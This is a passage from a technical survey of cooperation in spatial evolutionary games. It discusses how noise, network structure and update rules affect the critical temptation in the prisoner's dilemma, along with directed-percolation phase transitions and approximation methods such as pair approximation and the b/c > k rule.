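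With groups of two, cooperators on the square lattice, the honeycomb lattice and the random regular graph withstood the harshest conditions at a noise level above zero. When each group instead contained a player and all its neighbours, zero noise was best on all three networks, although the links were the same. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó argue that shared group membership effectively creates triangles by connecting players who are not neighbours. To check this, they repeated the comparison on the triangular lattice, which already has triangles, and found that zero noise was best for both group sizes.

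### Zero noise and almost zero noise

Takiguchi and Nemoto's simulations suggest a further exception. They placed 100,000 players on a random regular graph with four neighbours each. Each player collected a payoff only from the group around itself, so the payoff depended on nobody beyond its immediate neighbours. Cooperators nevertheless survived at K = 0 whenever r was above 2.5.

For r between 2.5 and 5, a cooperator earns more than a neighbouring defector exactly when it has more cooperating neighbours. The same is true in the prisoner's dilemma with the simplified payoffs, for any T between 1 and 3/2. At zero noise only the order of the payoffs matters, so both games should develop identically, and cooperators should survive in the prisoner's dilemma too. But Vukov and colleagues found that T_c approaches 1 on this kind of graph.

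Closed rings of cooperators may explain the difference. On a large random graph, a ring can be so long that each defector beside it touches only one member. If no other cooperators are near, these defectors earn T while every member earns at least 2, so the ring lasts forever at zero noise. With any noise, a member will eventually copy a defector. The members on either side then lose a cooperating neighbour, and defection can spread along the ring.

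At low noise this takes a very long time. At T = 1.1 and K = 0.05, a ring member copies a defector about once in every 66 million times it compares itself with one, so the ring could easily look permanent in a simulation of a few thousand steps. Claims about "zero noise" therefore depend on whether noise is absent or merely small and, if it is small, on how long the simulation runs.

### Imposing a strategy instead of adopting one

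Under the usual rule, a player may adopt a neighbour's strategy on its turn. Wu and Holme also tried the reverse, where the player may impose its own strategy on a random neighbour and the chance of this depends on payoffs in the same way. At K = 0.3, the reversed rule led to fewer cooperators and a lower critical temptation on the square, eight-neighbour and kagome lattices. On the square lattice, it also narrowed the range of noise levels at which cooperators survived.

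Their example is a defector on the square lattice between two cooperators, one earning 3 and the other 1. If the defector would copy them with probabilities w₁ and w₂, its chance of switching when it adopts is

(w₁ + w₂)/4,

since it draws each of its four neighbours equally often. If the cooperators impose their strategy instead, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − w₁/4)(1 − w₂/4),

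which is smaller by w₁w₂/16. At T = 1.05 and K = 0.3, the two chances are 24.4 and 24.3 per cent.

This difference comes from how the simulation schedules turns. Wu and Holme gave every player one turn per round, in shuffled order, so each player reconsiders its strategy once per round under adoption, but under imposition it may be targeted several times in one round and not at all in the next. If the simulation instead drew a player at random for every step, each pair of neighbours would be equally likely to come up in either direction, and the two rules would be identical on any network where all players have the same degree. With unequal degrees they would still differ, because well-connected players are copied more often under adoption and targeted more often under imposition.

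### Random payoffs

Noise can also enter through the payoffs. Szabó and Fáth describe simulations from 2006 in which Matjaž Perc kept K very low and added a random amount between −σ and σ to the payoffs. As σ increased, the share of cooperators rose to a peak and then fell, much as it does when K increases on the square lattice. Perc and Marhl (2006), in *Evolutionary and dynamical coherence resonances in the pair approximated prisoner's dilemma game*, compare this to coherence resonance, a physical effect in which a system behaves most regularly under moderate random disturbance.

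*Noise-guided evolution within cyclical interactions* (2007) attributes the peak to noise reversing some payoff comparisons more easily than others. With T = 1 + r, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −r, a defector gains only r more than a cooperator facing the same opponent, while mutual cooperation gives each player 1 more than mutual defection. If r = 0.02 and each payoff has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, R exceeds T in 47 per cent of cases, but P exceeds R in only 0.02 per cent. The noise hides the advantage of defecting but not that of mutual cooperation. With a standard deviation of 2, P exceeds R in 36 per cent of cases, so the advantage of mutual cooperation is largely hidden too.

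In Perc's *Chaos promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2006), payoff variations of a suitable size also help cooperators, even though they come from a chaotic but deterministic system of equations rather than from random noise.

Payoff noise that affects the whole population at once may help cooperation even without a network. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) finds that cooperators can then persist alongside defectors, though in a large population their stable share never exceeds one half.

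The effect of noise also depends on whether conditions keep changing. Kim and Son (2026), in *Effects of spatial environmental noise on evolution of cooperation*, varied the quality of the environment on a one-dimensional lattice with empty sites. When quality changed at random at every step, more noise widened the range of conditions in which cooperators did well, but also the range in which the whole population died out. When each site kept a fixed random quality, the boundary between cooperation and defection hardly moved.

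### Players who copy each other's noise level

So far every player has had the same fixed noise level, K. Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó gave each player its own K and let players copy a neighbour's K by the same rule they used to copy strategies, but independently of strategy. On the square lattice at T = 1.05, they started with five values of K. After about 1,000 steps only one was left, close to the value that produces the most cooperators when all players share the same K.

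Payoffs can select among noise levels only while both strategies are present. In a run where every available noise level K was outside the range in which cooperators survive, the cooperators had died out after 2,600 steps. All players then earned nothing, so the noise levels spread or disappeared by chance.

On the kagome lattice at T = 1.1, the outcome depended on the noise levels available at the start. If all were below 0.038, K drifted towards zero. If all were above that value but low enough for cooperators to survive, or if they covered the whole range, K settled at about 0.21. Above T = 1.185, the lowest noise level available always displaced the others.

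## Is the collapse at the critical temptation a phase transition?

A phase transition is an abrupt change in a large system's character when some parameter passes a critical value. A magnet, for example, loses its magnetism when heated past a certain temperature. In the spatial prisoner's dilemma the parameter is the temptation, and at T_c a mixture of cooperators and defectors gives way to defectors only. With noisy pairwise comparison, this is a well-studied kind of phase transition. Cooperation also collapses under best-neighbour imitation, but in jumps that fit none of the standard kinds.

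### Cooperation dies out like an epidemic

The all-defector state is absorbing, meaning that cooperation cannot return from it, just as a disease cannot return after its last carrier recovers. The simplest model of a process with an absorbing state is directed percolation. Each active site on a lattice activates each of its neighbours in the next time step with probability p, then becomes inactive unless a neighbour reactivates it. Activity always dies out if p is below a critical value, and persists on a large lattice if p is above it. The name comes from liquid seeping through a porous material in one direction, which corresponds to the forward direction of time.

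Szabó and Tőke recognised the same process in cooperators close to extinction, whose clusters wander, split, merge and vanish. They relied on a conjecture by the physicists Peter Grassberger and Hans-Karl Janssen that all models with one kind of activity and a single absorbing state behave alike near extinction, unless they have some special symmetry. The game has two absorbing states, but near T_c it can reach only the all-defector state.

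The conjecture leads to a numerical prediction. Just below T_c, the share of cooperators ρ should follow

ρ ∝ (T_c − T)^β.

The exponent β depends on the dimension of the lattice but not on the payoffs, the noise level or the exact copying rule. For directed percolation in two dimensions, *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) gives β = 0.584. Szabó and Tőke measured it at two noise levels, and Hauert and Szabó measured it in the strict game:

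| Four-neighbour square lattice | T_c | β |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0, with self-play, K = 0.1 | 1.8472 | 0.56 ± 0.03 |
| S = 0, with self-play, K = 0.5 | 1.6644 | 0.59 ± 0.03 |
| S = 1 − T, no self-play, K = 0.1 | 1.0211 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |

All three exponents agree with the prediction, although the critical temptations range from 1.02 to 1.85. An exponent below 1 means the curve becomes steeper as it approaches T_c. When the distance to T_c shrinks 100-fold, the share of cooperators falls only about 15-fold, and the rest of the fall happens over the small distance that remains.

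Later work measured other exponents, which is a stronger test because a single exponent could match by coincidence. *Dynamic Phase Transition in Prisoner's Dilemma on a Lattice with Stochastic Modifications* (2009) examines two ways of adding randomness to the lattice game and finds directed percolation in both. The largest test is *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (2026), which uses triangular lattices of up to 4,096 by 4,096 players and runs of up to a million steps. At the threshold, the share of cooperators fell in proportion to t^(−0.45), as directed percolation predicts. At that rate, a further tenfold fall requires a run about 170 times as long. Slightly away from the threshold, the share either fell faster, towards extinction, or levelled off.

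Defectors die out in the same way at the lower threshold. A lone defector among cooperators earns more than any of its neighbours, so one of them copies it, and the two then lower each other's payoffs. In Szabó and Tőke's model, if T is below 4/3, one of the pair soon switches back to cooperation. If the newcomer is the one still defecting, the defector has in effect moved one step. Small gangs of defectors therefore wander, merge and vanish, as clusters of cooperators do near T_c. At K = 0.5, Szabó and Tőke found an exponent of 0.62 ± 0.05 at this threshold. At K = 0.1 they found no clear power law there. They attribute this to how unevenly the gangs' behaviour changes with T when noise is low.

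Changing the noise level can also cause the transition at a fixed temptation. On the square lattice, cooperators survive only within a range of noise levels, and according to Szabó and colleagues, the transitions at both ends of that range belong to the directed percolation class.

### A straight line on random graphs

On a random regular graph, the share of cooperators falls linearly to zero, so β = 1. Vukov and colleagues found this with four neighbours per node and populations of up to 4 million. Hauert and Szabó found the same on a random regular graph and on a square lattice with only 3 per cent of its links rewired.

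A simple balance gives the straight line. Suppose that a few scattered cooperators multiply at a net rate ε each, and that crowding costs each of them aρ. Then

dρ/dt = ερ − aρ²,

and the population settles at ρ = ε/a. The rate ε reaches zero at T_c and is roughly proportional to T_c − T just below it, so the share of cooperators is too.

The balance assumes that every cooperator has the average share of cooperators among its neighbors. This is nearly true on a large random graph, where the descendants of a root cooperator soon spread into separate branches. On a lattice, the descendants stay close together and crowd one another even when cooperators are rare overall. Directed percolation has β = 1 in four or more dimensions and on trees, which large random graphs resemble.

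Physicists call this straight-line decline "mean-field", but the network still matters. Cooperators on a random regular graph survive at temptations above 1, unlike those in a well-mixed population.

### Jumps without noise

As noise falls, the smooth curve develops steps. At K = 0.1, Szabó and Tőke's data already show them at T = 4/3 and 3/2, where the order of two payoffs reverses. Under best-neighbour imitation, the steps become discontinuities.

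These jumps are hard to classify. Kolotev, Malyutin and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games*, simulated the eight-neighbour lattice with self-play, where the share of cooperators drops at T = 9/5 from between 70 and 90 per cent to about 32 per cent. The game runs identically for every T between one threshold and the next, so moving T from 1.78 to 1.79 changes nothing, and there is no gradual approach to the critical value from which to measure an exponent β.

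The clusters also lack the usual signs of a critical point, where clusters of all sizes occur and their numbers follow a power law. Kolotev and colleagues found that large clusters of defectors became exponentially rarer with size on both sides of the threshold. The characteristic size rose from about 8 players at T = 1.79 to about 56 at T = 1.81, but it stayed finite. They conclude that these transitions are sharp but unlike any known in statistical mechanics.

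The jumps persist on large lattices and in long runs. Antonov, Burovski and Shchur (2021), in *Mean-field interactions in evolutionary spatial games*, simulated the version without self-play on 400 by 400 lattices, running 10,000 rounds before measuring. Within the prisoner's dilemma, they found jumps at 3/2, 8/5 and 5/3, and lattices twice as wide gave much the same results.

They also showed how to remove the jumps. In a modified game, each player's payoff includes a small extra term proportional to the current share of cooperators in the whole population, f. A cooperator with m cooperating neighbours and a defector with n then earn the same when

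T = (m + f)/(n + f).

The thresholds now shift as f, the share of cooperators, changes. At T = 1.55, for example, a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours earns the same as a defector with five when f = 0.45, and f stays near that value. As T varies, f follows a continuous curve with kinks. The jumps in the original game therefore arise because payoffs can only be whole numbers or whole multiples of T.

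### Rectangles and stars

José Segovia-Martín asked which groups of cooperators remain after the collapse. In the simulations for *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, 10,000 players with eight neighbours each used best-neighbour imitation with the simplified payoffs. Half of them cooperated at the start. For each temptation and each network, Segovia-Martín ran 1,000 simulations of 100 steps and classified every surviving cluster by shape. The average shares of cooperators were:

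| T | Eight-neighbour lattice | Random regular graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 93.7% | 91.7% |
| 1.30 | 90.3% | 43.4% |
| 1.45 | 88.0% | 19.0% |
| 1.55 | 88.3% | 0.3% |
| 1.60 | 43.0% | 0.2% |
| 1.65 | 20.9% | 0.3% |
| 1.67 | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 1.80 | 0.005% | 0.4% |
| 2.00 | 0.0008% | 0.03% |

Cooperation starts to fall at a much lower T on the random graph than on the lattice, just above T = 1.10, where the first threshold (8/7) lies. But from T = 5/3 upwards, the random graph has more cooperators.

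Above T = 5/3, all the survivors on the lattice were full rectangles with sides of at least three players. At T = 1.67, about three quarters were 3 × 3 blocks and most of the rest were 3 × 4. On the random graph, most survivors above about T = 1.5 were completed stars, in which a central cooperator (the hub) has eight cooperating neighbours (the leaves). Some had two linked hubs and 14 leaves in total.

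A star grows by converting the hub's remaining defecting neighbours. If m of the hub's neighbours cooperate, the hub earns m. A defecting neighbour that touches q cooperators, including the hub, earns qT. It can copy the hub only if

m > qT,

and if none of its other neighbours earns more than the hub does. With no other cooperators nearby, q is 1, and two leaves are enough for any T below 2. Each stray cooperator beside the defector adds T to its payoff and raises the number of leaves that the hub needs:

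| Strays beside the defector | q | Leaves needed at T = 1.1 | Leaves needed at T = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | impossible |

Segovia-Martín writes that at T = 1.6 even a hub with five leaves cannot convert a defector that has one stray beside it. The inequality does not support this, since 5 is more than 3.2. The defector would need three strays beside it to resist conversion.

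If the defector earns more than the hub, the star usually stops growing and also loses its hub, because the hub touches this defector and copies it unless a leaf earns even more. Once the hub defects, the leaves lose the neighbour whose high payoff kept them cooperating. This can't happen to a completed star, because no defector touches its hub. Its leaves earn only 1 each, but they keep cooperating because the hub next to them earns 8. An isolated completed star therefore survives for any T below 8. It does not grow, because each defector beyond the leaves earns T and its only cooperating neighbour is a leaf earning 1.

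At T = 1.7, a defector must touch five cooperators to earn more than the hub of a completed star. A defector beside the star touches only one leaf, so it needs four cooperators from outside the star. A defector facing the middle of a side of a 3 × 3 block touches three members and needs only two others. This difference may explain why more cooperators survive on the random graph. In the random start, a player and all eight of its neighbours cooperate with probability 1/2⁹, so each run begins with about 20 such groups on either network. On the lattice they are 3 × 3 blocks, and on the random graph nearly all are complete stars. At T = 1.80, an average of 2.8 clusters per run survived on the random graph, compared with 0.05 on the lattice. Some of the surviving stars must have been completed after the run began, so the two averages do not measure survival alone.

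### Too rare, or unable to grow?

Segovia-Martín concludes that the collapse is "kinetic rather than critical". On this view, rectangles and stars of cooperators remain stable throughout, but cooperation drops because stray cooperators and unfinished shapes prevent these groups from forming and spreading.

The claim about stability is right for isolated groups. As for the claim about rarity, each run starts with about 20 fully cooperating groups, so they are not especially rare at first, but their surroundings destroy most of them within a few steps.

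But rarity does not explain the size of the drop on the lattice at 5/3. At T = 1.65, the mean share of cooperators was 0.209, with a standard deviation of 0.140 across runs. If some runs lost all their cooperators and the others settled at a common share, these figures imply that 69 per cent of runs kept cooperators, at a share of 0.30. The number of clusters per run also gives 69 per cent, and Antonov and colleagues found a share of 0.3 on larger lattices after thousands of rounds.

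If groups capable of growing occur independently, a 31 per cent chance that a run has none corresponds to about 1.2 such groups per run. At T = 1.67, an average of 0.23 rectangles survived per run. Viable groups therefore became about five times rarer, while the share of cooperators fell almost a thousandfold. The main difference is that below 5/3 a single group can spread until cooperators make up 30 per cent of the lattice, but above 5/3 a rectangle of nine or twelve players stays that size.

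The earlier drop on the lattice, at 8/5, occurs while rectangles can still grow, which is Segovia-Martín's reason for calling it kinetic. But blocks of defectors begin to grow at the same temptation, and Antonov and colleagues' long runs show that the lower level persists. Waiting longer would not restore the cooperation. (The 43 per cent at T = 1.60 belongs to neither side of this drop, because a defector with five cooperating neighbours and a cooperator with eight earn exactly the same there.)

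On the random graph, the evidence fits Segovia-Martín's account better, because completed stars survive at every temptation tested, and temptation affects only whether partial stars can grow into complete ones. At T = 2.00, an isolated hub with two leaves earns no more than the defectors around it, so it can no longer grow. At this value, the average number of surviving clusters per run fell from 2.8 to 0.3, and a few of those remaining were chains of three that had never grown.

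The short length of the runs matters most on the random graph between T = 1.15 and 1.45. Segovia-Martín found no stable clusters there after 100 steps, and at T = 1.45 about 180 clusters per run were still changing, so the shares in this range may not be final. At high temptation, nearly all the surviving clusters had stopped changing, so longer runs would add little. Each player had eight neighbours in all the simulations, and all the random-graph runs used the same graph. Segovia-Martín suggests that on other regular networks the typical surviving cluster will also contain a player whose neighbours all cooperate, but does not test this.

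### How many cooperators at the start?

Without noise, the final share of cooperators often depends on the initial share. If 10 per cent of players cooperated initially instead of half, a population of 10,000 would start with a fully cooperating neighbourhood in only about one in 100,000 runs.

On lattices of a million players, Szabó and Fáth found that the final share of cooperators depended on the initial share at T = 1.35 but not at T = 1.65. Antonov and colleagues report no such dependence at any temptation once they discard runs in which all cooperators vanish immediately. This is hard to reconcile with the result at T = 1.35.

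The initial share of cooperators can produce a separate phase transition. In *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Han-Xin Yang, Zhihai Rong and Wen-Xu Wang studied when cooperators join into one cluster that spans the whole population. They used a four-neighbour lattice with up to 1,600 by 1,600 players, who copied their best neighbour one at a time in random order. This is ordinary percolation, which concerns whether a pattern is connected, whereas directed percolation concerns whether activity survives over time.

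| Temptation | Initial share needed for a spanning cluster |
|---|---|
| 1 < T < 4/3 | 75.5% |
| 4/3 < T < 3/2 | 100% |
| 3/2 < T < 2 | 95.5% |
| T > 2 | 100% |

In the first range, the size of the largest cluster and its fluctuations changed with population size almost exactly as they do when sites on a lattice fill at random. Between 3/2 and 2, they changed as they do in invasion percolation with trapping, a model in which one fluid displaces another but leaves pockets of it behind.

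Oddly, a spanning cluster of cooperators is possible when the temptation T is between 3/2 and 2, but not when it is between 4/3 and 3/2. Above 4/3, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns more than 4, the highest payoff a cooperator can get, so those neighbours copy it. Defection spreads until each defector has at most two cooperating neighbours, as in a 2 × 2 block. Above 3/2, the block is stable because each member earns 2T, which is more than 3, and the cooperators beside it earn only 3. Below 3/2, 2T is less than 3, so a member of the block switches back to cooperating. This gives the defectors next to it a third cooperating neighbour, and defection starts to spread again. Yang, Rong and Wang found that in this range even a single initial defector eventually produced a network of defectors that cut the cooperators into small clusters.

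*Cooperation percolation in spatial evolutionary games* (2019) finds that spanning clusters also appear above a threshold in the snowdrift game and in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. On random graphs, the largest cluster goes through two transitions as the initial share of cooperators rises. It first grows continuously from nothing, and later jumps from small to very large.

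### A steady level that may not last

Strictly, a phase transition requires an infinite population, and in a finite population with noise, every mixture of cooperators and defectors is temporary. Cheng, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks*, examined how long such mixtures last and warned that many papers, including Szabó and Tőke's, treat them as permanent.

They describe the game as a Markov chain, a process in which the next arrangement of strategies depends only on the current one. With N players there are 2^N arrangements, and all but two of them are mixed. After an initial period, the population reaches what Cheng and colleagues call a quasi-equilibrium, in which the average share of cooperators barely changes. From then on, it remains mixed for another step with some fixed probability λ, so the mixture lasts on average

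1/(1 − λ) steps.

If λ is 0.999999, this is a million steps. A simulation of 10,000 steps would almost certainly show a level that looks permanent.

Cheng and colleagues calculated λ exactly only for the snowdrift game with 9 and 16 players, since even 36 players have 69 billion possible arrangements. The formula closely matched their simulated times. For the prisoner's dilemma they relied on simulations at K = 0.1, on square lattices and on networks with a few very well-connected players. On both, the time until one strategy took over rose sharply within a narrow range of payoffs, and more steeply in larger populations.

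This sharp rise is how the phase transition appears in a finite population. Above T_c, the number of cooperators shrinks by a roughly constant fraction per step, so the time to extinction grows only with the logarithm of the population size. Below T_c, the lifetime of the mixture grows exponentially with population size. The warning therefore matters little for the measurements of β, which come from lattices of up to a million players or more. It matters more for small populations and close to T_c, where so few cooperators remain that they can die out by chance while the population is still settling, as Hauert and Szabó caution. Repeating a simulation with more players helps to distinguish these chance extinctions from the extinction expected above T_c, because below T_c the mixture should last much longer in a larger population.

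The warning does not apply to the frozen rectangles and stars. Under best-neighbour imitation without noise, an arrangement in which no player would switch strategy is absorbing, so it lasts forever in a population of any size.

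## Can the critical temptation be calculated instead of simulated?

There is no known exact formula for T_c under pairwise comparison at ordinary noise levels. Researchers can approximate it by tracking small groups of neighbouring players, and larger groups generally give a better approximation. Exact formulas exist for very noisy copying, but most of them are for calculating whether payoffs make cooperators more likely to take over the population, rather than for calculating T_c.

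### Tracking pairs of neighbours

The calculation for a well-mixed population tracks only the share of cooperators and gives T_c = 1 whatever the network. Pair approximation also tracks q, the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates. Together, these two numbers determine how common each kind of pair is. For example, if 10 per cent of players cooperate and q is 0.4, a defector's neighbour cooperates with probability 0.1 × 0.6/0.9, or about 7 per cent.

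A player earns something from each of its neighbours, so its payoff depends on a group larger than a pair. Pair approximation estimates the probabilities of these larger groups from those of pairs. It assumes that each neighbour of a cooperator cooperates with probability q, independently of the others, and makes the same kind of assumption about the neighbours of defectors.

Szabó and colleagues used this method to calculate T_c for the square lattice. The method correctly allows cooperators and defectors to coexist when T is above 1, but it puts T_c much too high. As noise approaches zero, the calculated T_c goes to 2, while in simulations it goes to 1.

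A short calculation shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose cooperators are rare, there is no noise, and T is between 1 and 2.

1. A defector next to a cooperator almost certainly has no other cooperating neighbour, so it earns T.
2. The cooperator has three other neighbours. At least two of them cooperate with probability 3q² − 2q³. In that case the cooperator earns 2 or more, and the defector copies it if it draws it. Otherwise the cooperator earns at most 1 and copies the defector.
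3. Cooperators therefore gain ground if 3q² − 2q³ is more than one half, which means that q must be above 0.5.
4. The value of q also changes. Each recruit adds one link between cooperators, and each cooperator that defects removes as many such links as it had. If q starts above about 0.15, these changes balance when q is about 0.60. Cooperators then win 65 per cent of the comparisons.

When T is above 2, a cooperator needs all three of its other neighbours to cooperate, so q falls to zero from any starting value and cooperators die out. The calculated T_c is therefore exactly 2.

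The second step is mistaken because many of the cooperators with defecting neighbours are recent recruits at the tips of a cluster, and such a recruit has only one cooperating neighbour, the player it copied. Pair approximation gives it an average neighbourhood, so in the calculation it can often recruit others straight away, which it can't do on the square lattice without noise.

Pair approximation also cannot distinguish between networks of the same degree, because its equations include the number of neighbours but not loops. It gives the same T_c for the square and kagome lattices, although the simulated values at zero noise are 1 and 3/2 respectively.

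The method works better when copying is very noisy. Ferreira and colleagues applied it to their directed networks with self-play, where each player has z neighbours, and found that cooperators die out at

T_c = 3 + (1/K)(z − 1)²/(2z − 1)²

when K is large. This agrees with the value of about 3 in their simulations, while the calculation that ignores pairs gives 2. At low noise, however, pair approximation puts T_c close to z + 1. That is the loose upper limit obtained by comparing payoffs across a single link.

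### Tracking larger groups

The natural remedy is to follow all the possible arrangements of cooperators and defectors in a larger group of players. Each arrangement has its own equation for how its probability changes, and a computer solves all the equations together. A 2 × 2 block has 16 arrangements, a 3 × 3 block has 512 and a group of 11 players has 2,048, though symmetry reduces these numbers. Szabó and colleagues did this for several lattices and Vukov and colleagues for random networks, all with four neighbours per player:

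| Network | Players tracked together | Calculated T_c as noise approaches 0 | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Square lattice | 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Random regular graph | 5 or 8 | above 1 | 1 |
| Random regular graph | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Kagome lattice | 3 or 5 | 3/2 | 3/2 |

On the square lattice, both block sizes also reproduce the peak in T_c at a moderate noise level. The larger block comes closer to the simulated values.

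A group of four players gives the correct zero-noise limit on the square lattice, but even a group of eight does not on the random regular graph. One likely reason is that the four players on the lattice form a 2 × 2 block, which contains the lattice's shortest loop. The block can therefore represent a defector that touches two members of the same cluster, and such defectors stop clusters from growing there. A large random regular graph has almost no short loops. Clusters on it stop growing because recruits at the tips earn too little to recruit others, and a group must extend several links to include a founder, its recruits and the defectors beyond them. Vukov and colleagues conclude that long-range correlations, the absence of loops or both are important at low noise. Long-range correlations here mean that the strategies of players several links apart are related in ways that cannot be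 worked out from pairs.

The calculation needs only three players on the kagome lattice because clusters there grow by whole triangles. The same small groups also work for the random network of triangles, where the five-player calculation matches the simulations very well. On the lattice made of four-player groups, tracking one group overestimates T_c, but tracking two linked groups gives an accurate value for K below 0.3. The best group to track therefore depends on how clusters grow on the network, which researchers usually learn from simulations.

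### Tracking the number of cooperating neighbours

Approximate master equations group players by strategy and by m, the number of their neighbours that cooperate. If every player has four neighbours, m ranges from 0 to 4 for each of the two strategies, which gives ten classes. A player moves to another class when it switches strategy or when one of its neighbours does. Unlike pair approximation, these equations can represent a population in which unusually many cooperators have just one cooperating neighbour.

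They are still approximate, because they assume that a player's m is independent of its neighbours' values of m. They also ignore loops, so they describe an infinite branching tree.

Takiguchi and Nemoto derived these equations for the public goods game, not for the prisoner's dilemma. When the pot is multiplied by r, a cooperator that contributes 1 earns r(m + 1)/(k + 1) − 1 and a defector earns rm/(k + 1).

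Takiguchi and Nemoto found the boundaries at the two extremes of noise:

- At K = 0, only the order of the payoffs matters, and this order changes only when r equals k + 1 divided by a whole number. With four neighbours, these values are 5, 2.5, 5/3 and so on. Numerical solutions show that cooperators survive above r = 2.5 and die out below it.
- At very large K, the boundary is exactly r = k + 1, which is 5 with four neighbours. Cooperators take over above it, defectors take over below it, and the two never coexist.

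The boundary at large K is the point where the dilemma ends. When r is above 5, a cooperator gets back more from its own contribution than it put in, so it does better by cooperating whatever its neighbours do.

Simulations with 100,000 players agreed with both values. At noise levels in between, Takiguchi and Nemoto solved the equations numerically and found mostly qualitative agreement with the simulations. At low noise, the simulations have a sharp boundary near r = 4 that the equations don't reproduce.

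The equations also differ from the simulations when r is above 5 and there is no noise. The remaining defectors wander and merge, much as they do on a lattice near the lower threshold. In a finite network, only one group is eventually left, but in an infinite tree two groups may never meet, so the equations predict a lasting share of defectors.

Some of these results carry over to the prisoner's dilemma with the simplified payoffs. At K = 0, the public goods game with r between 2.5 and 5 develops in the same way as the prisoner's dilemma with T between 1 and 3/2. The comparison can be extended to higher temptations. With four neighbours, a cooperator beside a defector has at most three cooperating neighbours and the defector has at least one, so only a few payoff comparisons matter:

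| Temptation | When the cooperator earns more | Equivalent r | Outcome at K = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 < T < 3/2 | it has more cooperating neighbours than the defector | 2.5 to 5 | cooperators survive |
| 3/2 < T < 2 | the defector has one, the cooperator two or three | none | not settled by this game |
| 2 < T < 3 | the defector has one, the cooperator three | 5/3 to 2.5 | cooperators die out |

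The equations would therefore put T_c at either 3/2 or 2 when noise is exactly zero. These values do not hold for very small noise, where the simulated T_c is close to 1. At very large K, the equations also give T_c = 1.

Takiguchi and Nemoto also apply the method to the donation game. Cooperators can survive there only if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is above k/(k − 2), which is 2 for k = 4 neighbours. When noise is very large, they die out at any ratio.

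### Why b/c must exceed k

The mathematics is much easier under weak selection, when noise is so large that payoffs have little influence and strategies spread almost at random. The local arrangement of cooperators and defectors settles quickly while the overall share of cooperators changes slowly, so theorists can calculate the arrangement first and then add the small effect of payoffs.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, used this approach to find when a single cooperator has a better than 1/N chance of taking over a population of N players. Their main result is for death-birth updating, in which a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the vacant place, with better earners more likely to win. In the donation game, selection favours cooperation if

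b/c > k.

The rule comes from comparing a cooperator and a defector that compete for the same vacant place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. When copying is almost random, pair approximation shows that the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among them than the defector, whatever the overall share of cooperators. With four neighbours per player and 10 per cent of players cooperating, for example, the averages are 1.2 and 0.2. The extra cooperating neighbour adds b to the cooperator's payoff, while cooperating with all k neighbours costs ck, so the cooperator earns more if b is greater than ck.

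Pairwise comparison removes this advantage because the two players being compared are neighbours. As in the public goods game at very high noise, both have the same number of cooperating neighbours on average, and only the cooperator loses payoff by helping. In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak show that pairwise comparison leads to the same equation as birth-death updating, in which a successful player's offspring replaces a random neighbour. Selection never favours cooperation in the donation game under either rule.

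Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the b/c rule with a million simulation runs per setting, in populations of 100 and 500. They found that cooperation needed a ratio somewhat higher than k, and that the gap was smaller in the larger population. Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, give the exact condition for a finite population:

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With ten neighbours each, 100 players need a ratio of 12.25 and 500 players need about 10.4. If each player is linked to at least half the population, no ratio is high enough.

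Allen and Nowak derive this without pair approximation. For each type of updating, they compare a cooperator's average payoff with that of the players it competes against. These are two steps away under death-birth updating and one step away under pairwise comparison. The comparison requires knowing how similarity between players changes with distance. From n to n + 1 steps along a random walk, similarity falls by an amount proportional to

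Np_n − 1,

where p_n is the probability that a walk of n steps ends where it started. A walk of no steps always does, so p₀ = 1. A walk of one step never does, so p₁ = 0. A walk of two steps returns with probability 1/k, because the second step must retrace the first.

Under death-birth updating, the cost is multiplied by the loss of similarity between zero and two steps, N − 2, and the benefit by the loss between one and three steps, N/k − 2. Dividing N − 2 by N/k − 2 gives the exact critical benefit-to-cost ratio. The degree k enters only through the chance of retracing a step. Triangles would first matter for walks that return after three steps, but the calculation doesn't involve those walks, so the rule also holds on lattices with many triangles.

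For pairwise comparison, the corresponding condition is

−c(N − 1) + b(Np₁ − 1) > 0.

Since p₁ is zero, the left side is negative for any positive cost and benefit. Biologists often explain this result by saying that players compete with the same neighbours they help. Allen and Nowak find this explanation incomplete, because cooperation still fails when players interact on one network and copy each other on another.

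### The rule with the simplified payoffs

Ohtsuki and colleagues also give a condition for general payoffs. Under death-birth updating, a lone cooperator has a better than 1/N chance of taking over a large population if

(k + 1)²R + (2k² − 2k − 1)S > (k² − k + 1)T + (2k² + k − 1)P.

With R = 1 and S = P = 0, this reduces to

T < (k + 1)²/(k² − k + 1),

which is 25/13, or about 1.92, with four neighbours and 81/57, or about 1.42, with eight.

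A stricter test is whether a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators. Passing it requires T < (k + 1)/(k − 1). The two tests give the same answer in the donation game but not with the simplified payoffs. The same paper and Allen and Nowak's survey give the limits for other kinds of updating. Imitation updating here means that a player keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, and is more likely to choose a strategy with a higher payoff.

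| Updating | Lone cooperator beats 1/N: k = 4 | k = 8 | Cooperator beats defector: k = 4 | k = 8 | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | T < 1.92 | T < 1.42 | T < 1.67 | T < 1.29 | b/c > k |
| Imitation | T < 1.52 | T < 1.32 | T < 1.40 | T < 1.22 | b/c > k + 2 |
| Birth-death or pairwise comparison | T < 1 | T < 1 | T < 1 | T < 1 | never |

The limit on temptation depends on S here too. In the donation game, b/c = k corresponds to a temptation of k/(k − 1), or 1.33 with four neighbours. The limits with S = 0 are well above that, because a cooperator then loses nothing when it meets a defector.

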